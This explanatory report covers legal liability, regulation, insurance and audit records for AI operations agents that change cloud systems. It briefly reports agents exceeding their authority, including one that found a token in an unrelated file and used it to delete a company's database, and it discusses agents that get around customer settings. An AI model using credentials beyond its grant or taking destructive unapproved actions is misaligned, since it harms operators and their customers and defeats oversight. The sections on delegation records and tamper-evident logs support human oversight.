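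Autonoma offers four levels of autonomy. At the highest, agents act independently within guardrails the customer sets. But the licence requires the customer to review all generated outputs before using them in production, and recommendations for handling incidents "require Customer approval before execution". It isn't clear how a customer could use the highest level for incidents and comply with both conditions. If an autonomous agent broke a shop's checkout, the vendor could argue that the shop should have reviewed the change.

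The vendor disclaims liability for operational failures and business losses that result from "Generated Outputs", which it defines as content such as code, configurations and reports. A restart isn't obviously content, so the shop could argue that the disclaimer doesn't cover it. Google had the opposite problem, that actions might count as output, and solved it by stating that they don't.

Autonoma doesn't warrant that its diagnoses will be right or that its database recommendations won't cause data loss. It also defines "Emergent Behavior" as unexpected but "legitimate" actions that arise from agents working together, and doesn't warrant that these will be beneficial. That definition could help the vendor present a surprising mistake as a normal feature.

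The shop's best argument would probably rest on the vendor's warranty that the service will perform substantially as its documentation describes. If the documentation said that the agent never changes network routes and the agent changed one, the shop could argue that the vendor had breached the warranty. The warranty gives the shop a stronger basis for a claim than AWS's "as is" clause does, but only if the documentation is specific.

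In its service level agreement, Autonoma promises speed and availability, but not that its answers will be correct. For its operations product, Autonoma aims to detect incidents in under a minute and debug them in under ten, at least 95 per cent of the time. The largest credit is 25 per cent of the monthly fee, or $250 for a customer that pays $1,000 a month, and the customer must claim it within 30 days.

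The vendor also excludes outages caused by the customer or by another company's service, and it names AWS as an example. If AWS returned faulty monitoring data and the vendor's agent changed a healthy route because of it, the vendor could blame the data, while AWS could say that the change was an activity under the shop's account. Each could rely on a clause in its contract, and the shop would still have to pay for the repair.

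An organisation that builds its own agent may have a separate contract with the model's developer. Customers who use the Claude Platform on AWS accept Anthropic's commercial terms, although AWS arranges the billing. Google disclaims liability for models and agents that it offers under separate terms. A cloud provider's bill may therefore include services that its own contract doesn't cover.

### What can large customers change?

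Large customers can negotiate a signed agreement that replaces the standard one. Google's online terms don't apply to a customer that has signed an offline version for the same services. AWS's service terms also allow for "other" agreements. But AWS's standard agreement rejects any terms a customer adds to a purchase order, so the shop can't improve its position that way.

Outsiders can't easily find out what terms big customers get, because AWS treats the content, and even the existence, of its negotiations with a customer as confidential. AWS may well have accepted responsibility for an agent's mistakes in some private contract, but a smaller customer has no way to cite those terms and ask for the same.

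Lawyers for large buyers often ask for a cap of several times the annual fees. For an agent, which fees the cap is based on matters at least as much as the multiple. Ten times $12,000 is $120,000, which covers the repairs. Basing the cap on a $300,000 cloud bill would raise it to $300,000 without any multiple. With either change, the customer still couldn't recover lost sales unless AWS also agreed to drop the exclusion in clause 9.1. A provider has good reason to resist that, since one faulty agent could affect thousands of customers at once.

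The customer might do better with a more modest request, asking the provider to promise some of what its documentation already says. For example, the provider could promise that the agent will never delete a resource or act without approval. AWS already builds these limits into its agent, so the promises should be easy for it to make. A deletion by the agent would then be a breach, which would make the exception in clause 2.1 useful. It would also help to state that the cost of restoring systems and data is a direct loss.

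A smaller customer can still protect itself by limiting what the agent can do. A customer that pays $12,000 a year in fees and could lose $2,000,000 from a bad change should set the agent's permissions as if nobody will reimburse the loss.

### Will insurance pay?

Some insurers have started to exclude losses connected with AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These policies mainly cover injury, damage to physical property and claims such as libel, so they would rarely have paid for the shop's lost sales even without the exclusions.

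The shop is more likely to find cover in a cyber or business interruption policy. Some cyber policies pay for accidental system failures as well as attacks, but usually only after a waiting period of several hours, so a two-hour outage might not be covered even on the shop's busiest day. The insurer might also dispute whether anything failed, because the agent had valid permissions and the platform carried out its request correctly. The shop should get the insurer's written answer on that case before it lets an agent act without approval.

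The vendor's insurance also matters. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including the professional liability cover that technology companies buy. If a small vendor's policy contained such an exclusion, the shop could win its claim against a vendor that couldn't pay. In 2025, however, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, through a company called Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform badly.

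## What does the law require whatever the contract says?

In the EU, the UK and the US, an ordinary online shop may generally let an agent restart its checkout without anyone's approval. Banks and large cloud providers have less freedom, because some laws regulate how they change their systems. The shop is unlikely to recover lost sales under any of these laws. A court could still make someone pay for negligence, but no court appears to have decided a case about an AI agent's change to a cloud system.

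### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that supplies an AI system under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system at work. For the checkout, the agent's vendor is the provider and the shop is the deployer. A cloud company that builds an agent for its own switches is both provider and deployer.

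The vendor of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to trained people with enough authority. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so even a high-risk agent could work much as Azure SRE Agent does in Autonomous mode, as long as someone could watch and stop it.

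An operations agent would most plausibly count as high-risk if it were a "safety component" in the management of critical digital infrastructure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and redefined that term. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An introductory note to the amendment excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, service efficiency or better performance.

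The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit the category to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity and are used by an organisation that an EU country has designated as a critical entity. Cloud and datacentre companies can be designated, but an ordinary shop's checkout isn't on the list of critical services.

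| Agent | Safety component? | Critical digital infrastructure? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts the shop's checkout | No | No | No |
| Reconfigures a provider's shared switch | Probably not | Yes, if the provider is designated | Probably not |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud datacentre | Yes | Yes, if the provider is designated | Yes, if the provider is designated |

The agent that diagnoses a fault and changes a live switch is the hardest case. In the European Commission's draft, the category excludes software that manages trouble tickets, optimises a network or predicts its load, but none of those examples quite describes this agent. A bad change could also endanger people indirectly, for example by cutting off a hospital. Even so, the draft treats effects on a service's availability differently from physical harm, so the agent would probably fall outside the category.

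An agent that adjusts a datacentre's cooling to save electricity would also be outside, while one that shuts down overheating batteries could be inside. If one agent did both jobs, the vendor couldn't rely on the exclusion for systems meant "solely" for efficiency. The draft guidelines date from May 2026, before the new definition, so they don't settle such cases.

Vendors may not know which customers could make their systems high-risk. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the same system can be high-risk for a designated operator and not for anyone else, yet the operator needn't tell the vendor that it has been designated. The operator can instead use its purchasing documents to require the vendor to meet the high-risk rules.

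A customer can also take on the vendor's duties. If a datacentre operator used an ordinary operations agent to control its fire alarms, the operator could count as the provider of a high-risk system under the Act.

The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

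Which authority enforces the law depends partly on who made the model. The EU's AI Office supervises vendors that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as Google does with Gemini Cloud Assist. National authorities supervise most others, and remain responsible for high-risk critical infrastructure even when one company made both the model and the system.

A shop in the EU already has one mild duty. Under the amended Act, organisations that use AI at work must take measures to help their staff understand it, though they needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The shop could, for example, show its duty managers how the agent tends to misdiagnose faults before asking them to approve its repairs.

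### Banks and the Digital Operational Resilience Act

Financial firms face much stricter rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and many other financial firms since January 2025. It covers their technology whether or not they use AI.

Suppose a licensed payment company runs the shop's checkout and buys its agent from Microsoft. Under DORA, the company remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties when it outsources technology, so it can't answer its supervisor by blaming Microsoft if the agent breaks the checkout. Its board also bears ultimate responsibility for managing the risk.

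DORA requires the company to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes in a controlled way. A supplementary regulation requires the people or teams who approve changes to be independent of those who request and implement them. Fama and Jensen observed a similar separation in organisations, but the regulation makes it compulsory.

An agent that proposes, approves and executes its own changes would be hard to fit within that rule. The company could argue that its managers had already approved all restarts of the checkout, up to a fixed number a night. That argument is stronger for a tested playbook than for an agent told to fix the checkout by any permitted means.

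Emergency changes are treated differently. The company needs procedures for making them safely and for documenting, reassessing and approving them afterwards. It could therefore let an agent restart a failing checkout at 3 a.m. and have someone review the restart in the morning. If the agent made emergency changes every night, a supervisor might reasonably question whether they were still emergencies.

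DORA also requires every technology contract to describe the service, set service levels and oblige the supplier to help when an incident occurs. When the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also warn the firm about developments that could materially affect the service. The firm and its supervisor must have rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm needs a workable way to leave.

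These rights help a bank find out how an agent works, but DORA doesn't set minimum compensation. A bank could have full audit rights under a contract that caps the provider's liability at one year's fees.

The largest suppliers come under direct oversight too. In November 2025, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including the European businesses of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A lead overseer can demand information, inspect the company and make recommendations, including on how it rolls out patches and updates. The company then has 60 days to say it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't.

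An overseer could use these powers to ask AWS which changes its agents make to shared equipment without a person's approval, information an ordinary customer has no right to. But the overseer can impose daily penalties only for obstructing its inquiries, so it can't use them against a provider that rejects its recommendations. If a provider rejected an important recommendation, national supervisors could, as a last resort, require banks to suspend their use of the service.

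### Cloud providers under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers cloud providers directly, including the parts of their platforms unrelated to banks. Its definition of an incident includes anything that compromises the availability of a service, so a bad repair can count as an incident, as can an attack.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets detailed requirements for several kinds of digital company, including cloud providers, datacentre operators, managed service providers and online marketplaces. Its rules on change management cover software releases, configuration changes and emergency changes. A company must document each change and, depending on the risk, test it and assess its likely effects before making it. If an emergency prevents the company from following the normal procedure, it must record what it did and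 why.

Suppose a provider's agent reconfigures a shared switch and takes down the shop's checkout. The change clearly falls under these rules, unlike the shop's own restart. The provider would need to show that it had a suitable procedure and followed it. A simulation like the one Google's Actus gateway runs before each change would help, though the provider would also need a record of it.

The change-management rules don't expressly require a person to approve each change. A provider could plausibly make unattended repairs and still comply, if it tested and documented them properly. The rules therefore give a provider more freedom than DORA gives a payment company, even though the provider's mistake could disconnect far more people.

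NIS2 also requires a covered company's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee their implementation and take training. National law must allow managers to be held liable for breaching these duties. Managers should know if they have let an agent make repairs unattended, but they needn't approve every repair.

A site where other traders sell to consumers may be an online marketplace under NIS2 if it has at least 50 staff or is large enough financially. A shop that sells only its own goods isn't one. NIS2 might also cover the agent's vendor as a managed service provider, which it defines as a company that helps run or maintain customers' systems, including remotely. A vendor whose agent repairs customers' servers could meet that definition, but one that only licenses software for customers to run themselves probably wouldn't.

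Data-protection law is more likely to affect the ordinary shop. If its agent accidentally deletes order records containing customers' names and addresses, the loss can be a personal data breach even though nobody stole anything. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the shop must usually tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless the loss is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the shop can restore the records from a backup, it may not have to report the loss.

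### The UK's critical third parties

The UK has a separate regime for companies whose failure could threaten the stability of its financial system. The Treasury designates these "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise the services they sell to financial firms.

A designated provider must assess, record, test, verify and approve changes to those services before making them. The rule applies whether an engineer or an agent makes the change. It is stricter than the EU's rule for cloud providers because it expressly includes approval, but it doesn't specify that a person must approve each change individually.

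The rules took effect in January 2025, but a provider has no duties under them until the Treasury designates it. A year later, the Treasury had designated no providers, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised it for this. Banks stay responsible to their own regulators for what they outsource. The rules don't cover the shop's checkout, although the checkout might benefit if it shares equipment with a service that a designated provider sells to banks.

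### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a claim that no contract can exclude or cap. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

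The directive would still do almost nothing for the shop. Only a natural person (a human being, not a company) can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes.

The shop is a company, so it can't claim under the directive for its lost sales or order records. A sole trader is a natural person but still couldn't claim for the records, because they are business data. A shopper whose order never arrived would have suffered only a financial loss, and the directive doesn't cover financial loss alone.

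A family would have a better claim if an agent used by a photo-storage company deleted the only copy of the family's photographs. The family could claim against the agent's vendor, arguing that the agent was defective, or against the storage company, arguing that its service was defective. Neither company could rely on a liability cap. Compensation could cover the cost of recovering the files, but national law would determine whether it also covered their sentimental value.

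A court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence to a claimant, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. These rules should matter for agents, because a family can't easily find out why a model deleted something.

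The start date will cause some arguments over which agents the new directive covers. Microsoft and AWS were selling operations agents before 9 December, so the old rules still apply to those versions. A later update could bring an agent under the new directive if it substantially modifies the product. Switching to a newer model would presumably count if it changed the agent's behaviour or risks enough.

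The European Commission proposed a directive to help people prove negligence claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. So businesses that lose money in an outage still depend mostly on their contracts and on each country's ordinary law.

The four EU and UK regimes differ most in who can act on a breach:

| Regime | Who can enforce it | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
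| DORA | Financial supervisors; a lead overseer for critical suppliers | National penalties for firms; daily penalties for suppliers that obstruct oversight |
| NIS2 | National cybersecurity authorities | For the most important companies, countries must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| UK critical third parties | The Bank of England and the two financial regulators | Public censure, or restrictions on selling services to financial firms |

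The Product Liability Directive works differently, because the injured person brings the claim and receives the money.

### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

Under the common law, which judges develop through their decisions, an "agent" is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. If a shop's purchasing manager signs a contract within her authority, the contract binds the shop. It may also bind the shop when she exceeds her authority, if the shop led the other side to believe she was authorised to sign it.

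An AI agent doesn't fit this definition because it isn't a legal person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The shop therefore usually couldn't escape a shopper's claim by arguing that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow that, and the airline refused the refund. It suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

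Moffatt v. Air Canada supports holding the operator responsible to its customers, but it is of limited use for cloud agents. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot gave false information but didn't change a system. Its supplier wasn't a party to the case, so the tribunal had no reason to decide whether Air Canada could recover the damages from the supplier.

A vendor can still be an agent, because a company is a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US federal judge allowed a discrimination claim that the vendor of AI software for screening job applicants had acted as an employer's agent. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue. A similar argument about a cloud vendor would be strongest if the shop had handed over the whole job of running the checkout, not just bought a tool.

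### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a kind of loss that the law recognises. The harm must also have been foreseeable. Blycha and colleagues argue that an organisation can't defend itself by saying that its agent was unpredictable. Agents are publicly known to have exceeded their instructions and destroyed data, so an organisation that uses one should foresee that kind of harm, even if it couldn't have predicted the exact mistake.

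The argument is persuasive for destructive changes. After PocketOS lost its database, a company that gave its agent an unrestricted token would struggle to call a similar deletion unforeseeable. But foreseeable harm doesn't by itself make the company liable, because the law requires only reasonable precautions.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

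B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only sometimes work, P should be the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm. This is nearly the same comparison as the rule for deciding when to ask for approval, except that L now means other people's losses.

Suppose a wrong deletion would cost the restaurants that buy from the shop $500,000. In the earlier illustrative figures, the agent is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the duty manager catches 60 per cent of its errors and asking her costs $1,550. Approval would save the restaurants 0.02 × 0.6 × $500,000 = $6,000 on average, which is more than it costs, so skipping it would look careless. If a backup cut their possible loss to $50,000, approval would save only $600, and the shop could reasonably let the agent proceed without it. Courts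 weigh the danger against the cost of avoiding it, though they don't usually calculate like this.

The restaurants might still lose, because courts in many US states and in England often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially where a contract already deals with the risk. Most outages cause that kind of loss. The shop would face the same obstacle in a claim against its vendor, along with any cap in the contract.

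English law gives some protection against such caps. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that limits its liability for negligence must generally show that the term is reasonable. Important exceptions apply to international contracts, so a shop should first check which country's law governs its agreement.

### Delta's claim against CrowdStrike

Gross negligence is a much more serious failure of care than ordinary negligence. In Georgia, it means failing to take even the slight care that a careless person with common sense would take. A court may refuse to let a grossly negligent company rely on a liability cap.

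*Delta v. CrowdStrike* may test how far that exception goes. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective update to computers running its Falcon software. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed much of the case to continue, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

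The update is a useful comparison, even though it wasn't an AI agent's work, because a supplier's software changed customers' live systems very quickly and without the customers' approval of that particular change.

Delta's most important allegation is that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on one computer first. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the judge's summary of this allegation. The judge also noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". She held that these allegations were enough to state a claim for gross negligence.

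Delta still has to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* explains that a Georgia court can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain that the claim must fail.

The judge dismissed part of Delta's fraud case. Transportation Today reports that the judge also threw out Delta's product liability claim, but CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* says Delta had withdrawn it before the ruling. CRN's account is more specific and probably right. Either way, the case won't settle whether defective software of this kind is a product under Georgia law.

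The damages Delta could recover depend heavily on the contract. AirlineGeeks reports that the contract and Georgia law cap any damages, while TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* explains that proof of gross negligence would override a limit in the "single-digit millions" of dollars. These accounts are compatible if the cap applies to Delta's other contractual claims but not to its gross negligence claim. Even a $9 million cap would be less than 2 per cent of the roughly $500 million Delta is seeking.

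CrowdStrike also argued that Delta's poor IT systems had kept the airline offline for days after its rivals had recovered. A customer that sues over an agent's mistake should expect the same argument. If the shop had no usable backup, the vendor could accept that its agent deleted the records but still dispute how much of the loss the agent caused.

Judging by this case, it is probably an ordinary mistake when a tested agent misreads an unusual fault. A vendor that sent a new version to every customer without trying it on a single system would be closer to what Delta alleges. The vendor would be most exposed if it knew that the new version deleted databases but left it running.

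Delta can also pursue a claim for computer trespass, based on its allegation that CrowdStrike installed an unauthorised backdoor in its computers. That claim depends on whether CrowdStrike had permission, rather than on how careful it was. A customer might make a similar argument if a vendor deliberately designed its agent to get around the customer's settings. The argument would be harder to make if the agent did so by accident, because Georgia's computer trespass law requires someone to know they are acting without authority.

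No court appears to have decided yet whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. In May 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, upheld a ruling for CrowdStrike in a separate lawsuit. The court gave no reasons and didn't designate the decision for publication, so the decision offers little guidance on Delta's claims.

A newer case concerns the developer's duties more directly. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A ruling could clarify how much care a developer owes to strangers, though attacking someone else's system is very different from botching a repair the customer authorised.

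### Bills in the US Congress

Several American proposals would make it easier to hold AI companies liable, but none is law. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

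The draft could help people who have no contract with anyone in the supply chain. For example, the car rental businesses that lost their bookings had no contract with Anthropic, whose model PocketOS's agent used. They would be natural claimants. PocketOS would be a harder case because it had chosen to use the agent, and its claim would depend largely on how the final text defined a third party.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has proposed a similar idea. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

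Other proposals would place duties on more of the companies involved. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft Trump America AI Act, which would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. That draft might strengthen the shop's argument against the developer, but also its customers' claims against the shop. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability regime for AI, but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says it is unclear whether the administration would support that.

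The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is mainly about federal oversight of the most advanced AI. That oversight might reduce the risk that a developer releases a dangerous model, but it wouldn't by itself compensate a shop for losses from a bad restart.

Any law that helps third parties sue would also have to deal with indemnities. A liability cap in AWS's contract can't bind a restaurant that never signed it, so the restaurant could sue AWS for its full loss. But unless the law overrode the shop's indemnity to AWS, the shop could end up paying.

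## How can anyone show afterwards who authorised a change?

An operator can show who authorised an agent's change only if its systems recorded, at the time, whose authority the agent was acting on. Most logs record which credential was used for a request. That was usually enough when each credential belonged to one person or one script, but an agent may use an engineer's credential or share one with other software.

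### Why an ordinary log can mislead

If the online shop's agent restarts the checkout at 3.04 a.m. while signed in as the on-call engineer, the log will show her as the person who restarted it, even if she was asleep. The OpenID Foundation, the non-profit behind a widely used sign-in standard, says in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that an agent using a person's credentials looks exactly like that person in every audit log. Members of the group that wrote the response reported that insurers' agents were deciding claims while signed in as human adjusters.

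The shop could blame the engineer for a restart that the agent made without her seeing it. She could also blame the agent for a deletion she typed herself.

If the agent, the backup scripts and the deployment tool all sign in with a shared service identity such as "ops-service", the log entry for a deleted database contains no person's name and doesn't show which program acted.

Long-lived keys are no better as evidence. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, points out that a static key doesn't prove who is using it, because it works for anyone who has it. When PocketOS's agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database, Railway's platform received a valid request.

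The OpenID Foundation mainly recommends giving each agent its own identity. The log would then record which agent restarted the checkout, but not who allowed it to.

### What a sufficient record contains

A sufficient record covers the agent and its version, the person who delegated authority to it, the limits of that authority, the request, the approval, the action and the result. For the restart, it might look like this:

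| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | Operations agent, build 4.2; model version of 9 November; instructions, version 17 |
| Delegated by | Head of operations, on 12 November |
| Scope and expiry | Restart the production checkout, once per incident, until 31 December |
| Request | Memory alarm at 3.02 a.m. |
| Approval or standing policy | Restart policy, version 6, which the change board approved on 10 November; nobody approved this restart individually |
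| Exact action | Restarted the production checkout at 3.04 a.m. |
| Result | Checkout working at 3.05 a.m.; 14 payments dropped |

The version has to cover more than the model's name. The OpenID Foundation notes that two agents built on the same model can behave very differently if they have different instructions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to a digital signature of its current code and model. The platform would check that identity before every critical operation, so it could detect an agent altered since its approval.

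The policy also needs a version number, because an investigator needs the rule that applied at the time of the change, and someone may have edited it since. On Microsoft's internal platform, Malik and colleagues keep access rules in a version-controlled store like those programmers use for code, so investigators can see who changed a rule and who reviewed the edit.

The approval entry would help most in a case like Amazon's Kiro outage, where one line could settle whether the engineer approved the deletion.

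### Tokens that name both the person and the agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce much of this record automatically. The design builds on OAuth 2.0, which lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without their password, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who that person is. It also uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes if anyone alters the data.

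For the checkout, it would work like this:

1. The head of operations signs in with an identity provider, which issues a token describing her.
2. She registers the agent with the same provider. A second token describes the agent and can include its limitations.
3. She signs a third token, the delegation token. It contains hashes of the other two, says what the agent may do and when its authority ends, and can include an address for checking whether she has revoked it.
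4. The agent presents the delegation token with its request.
5. The cloud platform checks her signature, both identities, the scope and the expiry, and records them with the restart.

With on-behalf-of access in Azure SRE Agent, a manager lets the agent use her permissions for one command. The delegation token would also let her state narrower limits in advance and sign them.

South and colleagues advise writing those limits as a structured list of resources. A manager could type "restart the checkout but don't touch customer data", and a model could turn that into formal rules for her to approve. South and colleagues acknowledge that she might miss a mistake in the translation. It is worth keeping both her original request and the rules she signed, because a dispute may depend on how they differ.

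The design has two drawbacks. Setting up an agent could involve signing in to one service after another, and the identity provider could see which services the agent used. The second matters less to an organisation whose cloud provider already manages its identities and hosts its systems.

Deciding how long a token should last is harder. The OpenID Foundation says most agents' tokens should expire within minutes, and its members have seen companies store tokens that last four months. But if a token expires overnight, a manager who is asleep can't sign a new one.

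*Provable Authority* (2026) suggests avoiding this by keeping lasting authority separate from the credential the agent uses. The organisation maintains a versioned record of what each person and agent may do. Before each action, software checks the agent's authority against the current record and issues a credential that works only once. If the head of operations had withdrawn the agent's authority the previous afternoon, the check would fail.

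The protocol also handles limits that several agents share. Suppose the shop allows five restarts a night and has used four when two agents ask for another at the same time. The software reserves the fifth for one agent before issuing that agent's credential, and refuses the other.

### When one agent hands work to another

A request can pass from a person to her agent, then to a specialist agent and on to a third agent that runs an outside service. The OpenID Foundation warns that the final service may see only the last agent in the chain, with no sign of the person who started it. It recommends passing the history along and narrowing the authority at each hand-over:

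authority of last agent = person's authority ∩ first agent's limits ∩ … ∩ last agent's limits

Suppose the operations agent finds an abandoned copy of the checkout environment, "checkout-old", that costs the shop money every month. It asks another vendor's clean-up agent to delete the copy. The clean-up agent's role lets it delete any test environment, but the duty manager has authorised only this deletion.

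| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agents and versions | Operations agent, build 4.2; clean-up agent, build 1.9; model and instruction versions for each |
| Delegated by | Duty manager to operations agent at 2.10 p.m.; operations agent to clean-up agent at 2.12 p.m. |
| Scope and expiry | Operations agent: inspect or delete "checkout-old" until 2.40 p.m. Clean-up agent: delete "checkout-old" once, until 2.22 p.m. |
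| Request | Delete "checkout-old", which has served no shoppers for 60 days |
| Approval or standing policy | Duty manager approved this deletion at 2.10 p.m., after the prompt showed her the four disks and the date of the last backup |
| Exact action | Clean-up agent deleted "checkout-old" and its four disks at 2.13 p.m. |
| Result | Deletion succeeded. Added later: the 6 p.m. sales report failed because it still used one of the disks; an engineer restored the disk at 6.40 p.m. |

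The record shows that neither agent exceeded its authority here. If the clean-up agent had instead tried to delete the live checkout, the platform might have blocked it. If not, the record would show that the agent had exceeded its authority.

Under strict narrowing, an agent can't pass on authority it doesn't have. If the shop wants its operations agent to stay read-only, the manager has to delegate the deletion directly to the clean-up agent. Microsoft's internal agents avoid this problem by recommending playbooks, which have their own write permissions.

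OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 internet standard, already provides part of the technology. It lets a token name the party acting on someone's behalf and list earlier parties. But the earlier parties are listed for information only, so a service shouldn't use them to decide whether to allow a request.

South and colleagues suggest that the second agent write out how it understands its limits, get approval for that interpretation from the user or the first agent before starting work, and return a receipt for what it did. If the first agent gives the approval, the record should show that, because no person will have checked what the second agent thought it was allowed to do.

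Narrowing authority also doesn't protect against bad information. If the operations agent wrongly reports that an environment is unused, the clean-up agent can delete it without exceeding its authority. Malik and colleagues list such trust between agents as a problem that their access rules don't fully solve.

### Making the log hard to alter

A tamper-evident log lets people detect changes to old entries. The usual method is to include the previous entry's hash when calculating each new one:

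hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If an administrator later replaced the duty manager's name in entry 1, that entry's hash and every hash after it would change. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all to hide the edit. To make this detectable, the shop can regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. A rewritten log would then no longer match the hash the auditor holds.

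AWS CloudTrail records requests to a customer's AWS account. When the customer turns on validation, AWS delivers an hourly file with hashes of the recent logs, signs it and links it to the previous one. This would expose an edit to the logs by the customer's own administrator. It gives less protection against AWS, which holds the signing key, unless the customer keeps its own copies of the files.

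The hashes can't reveal an event that nobody logged, or an entry that was false from the start. The platform should therefore record the action and its result directly, instead of relying on the agent to report them.

### What cloud logs contain now

The main operations agents already leave much of the record an investigator needs, though not always in one place. With AWS Ops Agent, the approver's name is in CloudTrail, but the investigator needs the agent's separate journal to work out why it proposed the change.

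Azure SRE Agent's log shows what triggered a change. If the trigger was a response plan in Autonomous mode, an investigator would also need to find out who chose that mode and when. When the same agent works on Google Cloud, the action is recorded in Google's audit log, but the run mode is set on Microsoft's side. The customer would have to match the two companies' records, so it should check before an incident that they share a request number or at least have consistent timestamps.

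### The state of the standards in late 2026

No single standard yet covers the whole record. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) wrote *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems. In February 2026, the paper asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie those actions back to a person's authorisation.

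*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In mid-November, the NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still listed the project as soliciting comments. The centre had released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but hadn't yet published a draft project description, so its planned practice guide is probably some way off. The first phase also excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, for which it is hardest to find out who is responsible.

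NIST has moved faster on the tokens themselves, and in September it finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). The guidelines matter here because a delegation token is poor evidence of who authorised a change if a thief could have used it. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October, the second post in the series that began with *Back to the Future*.

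That first post describes several standards that could each supply part of the record:

| Standard | What it could contribute | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | A verifiable identity for each running program | Available |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Evidence that whoever presents a token is its rightful holder | Available |
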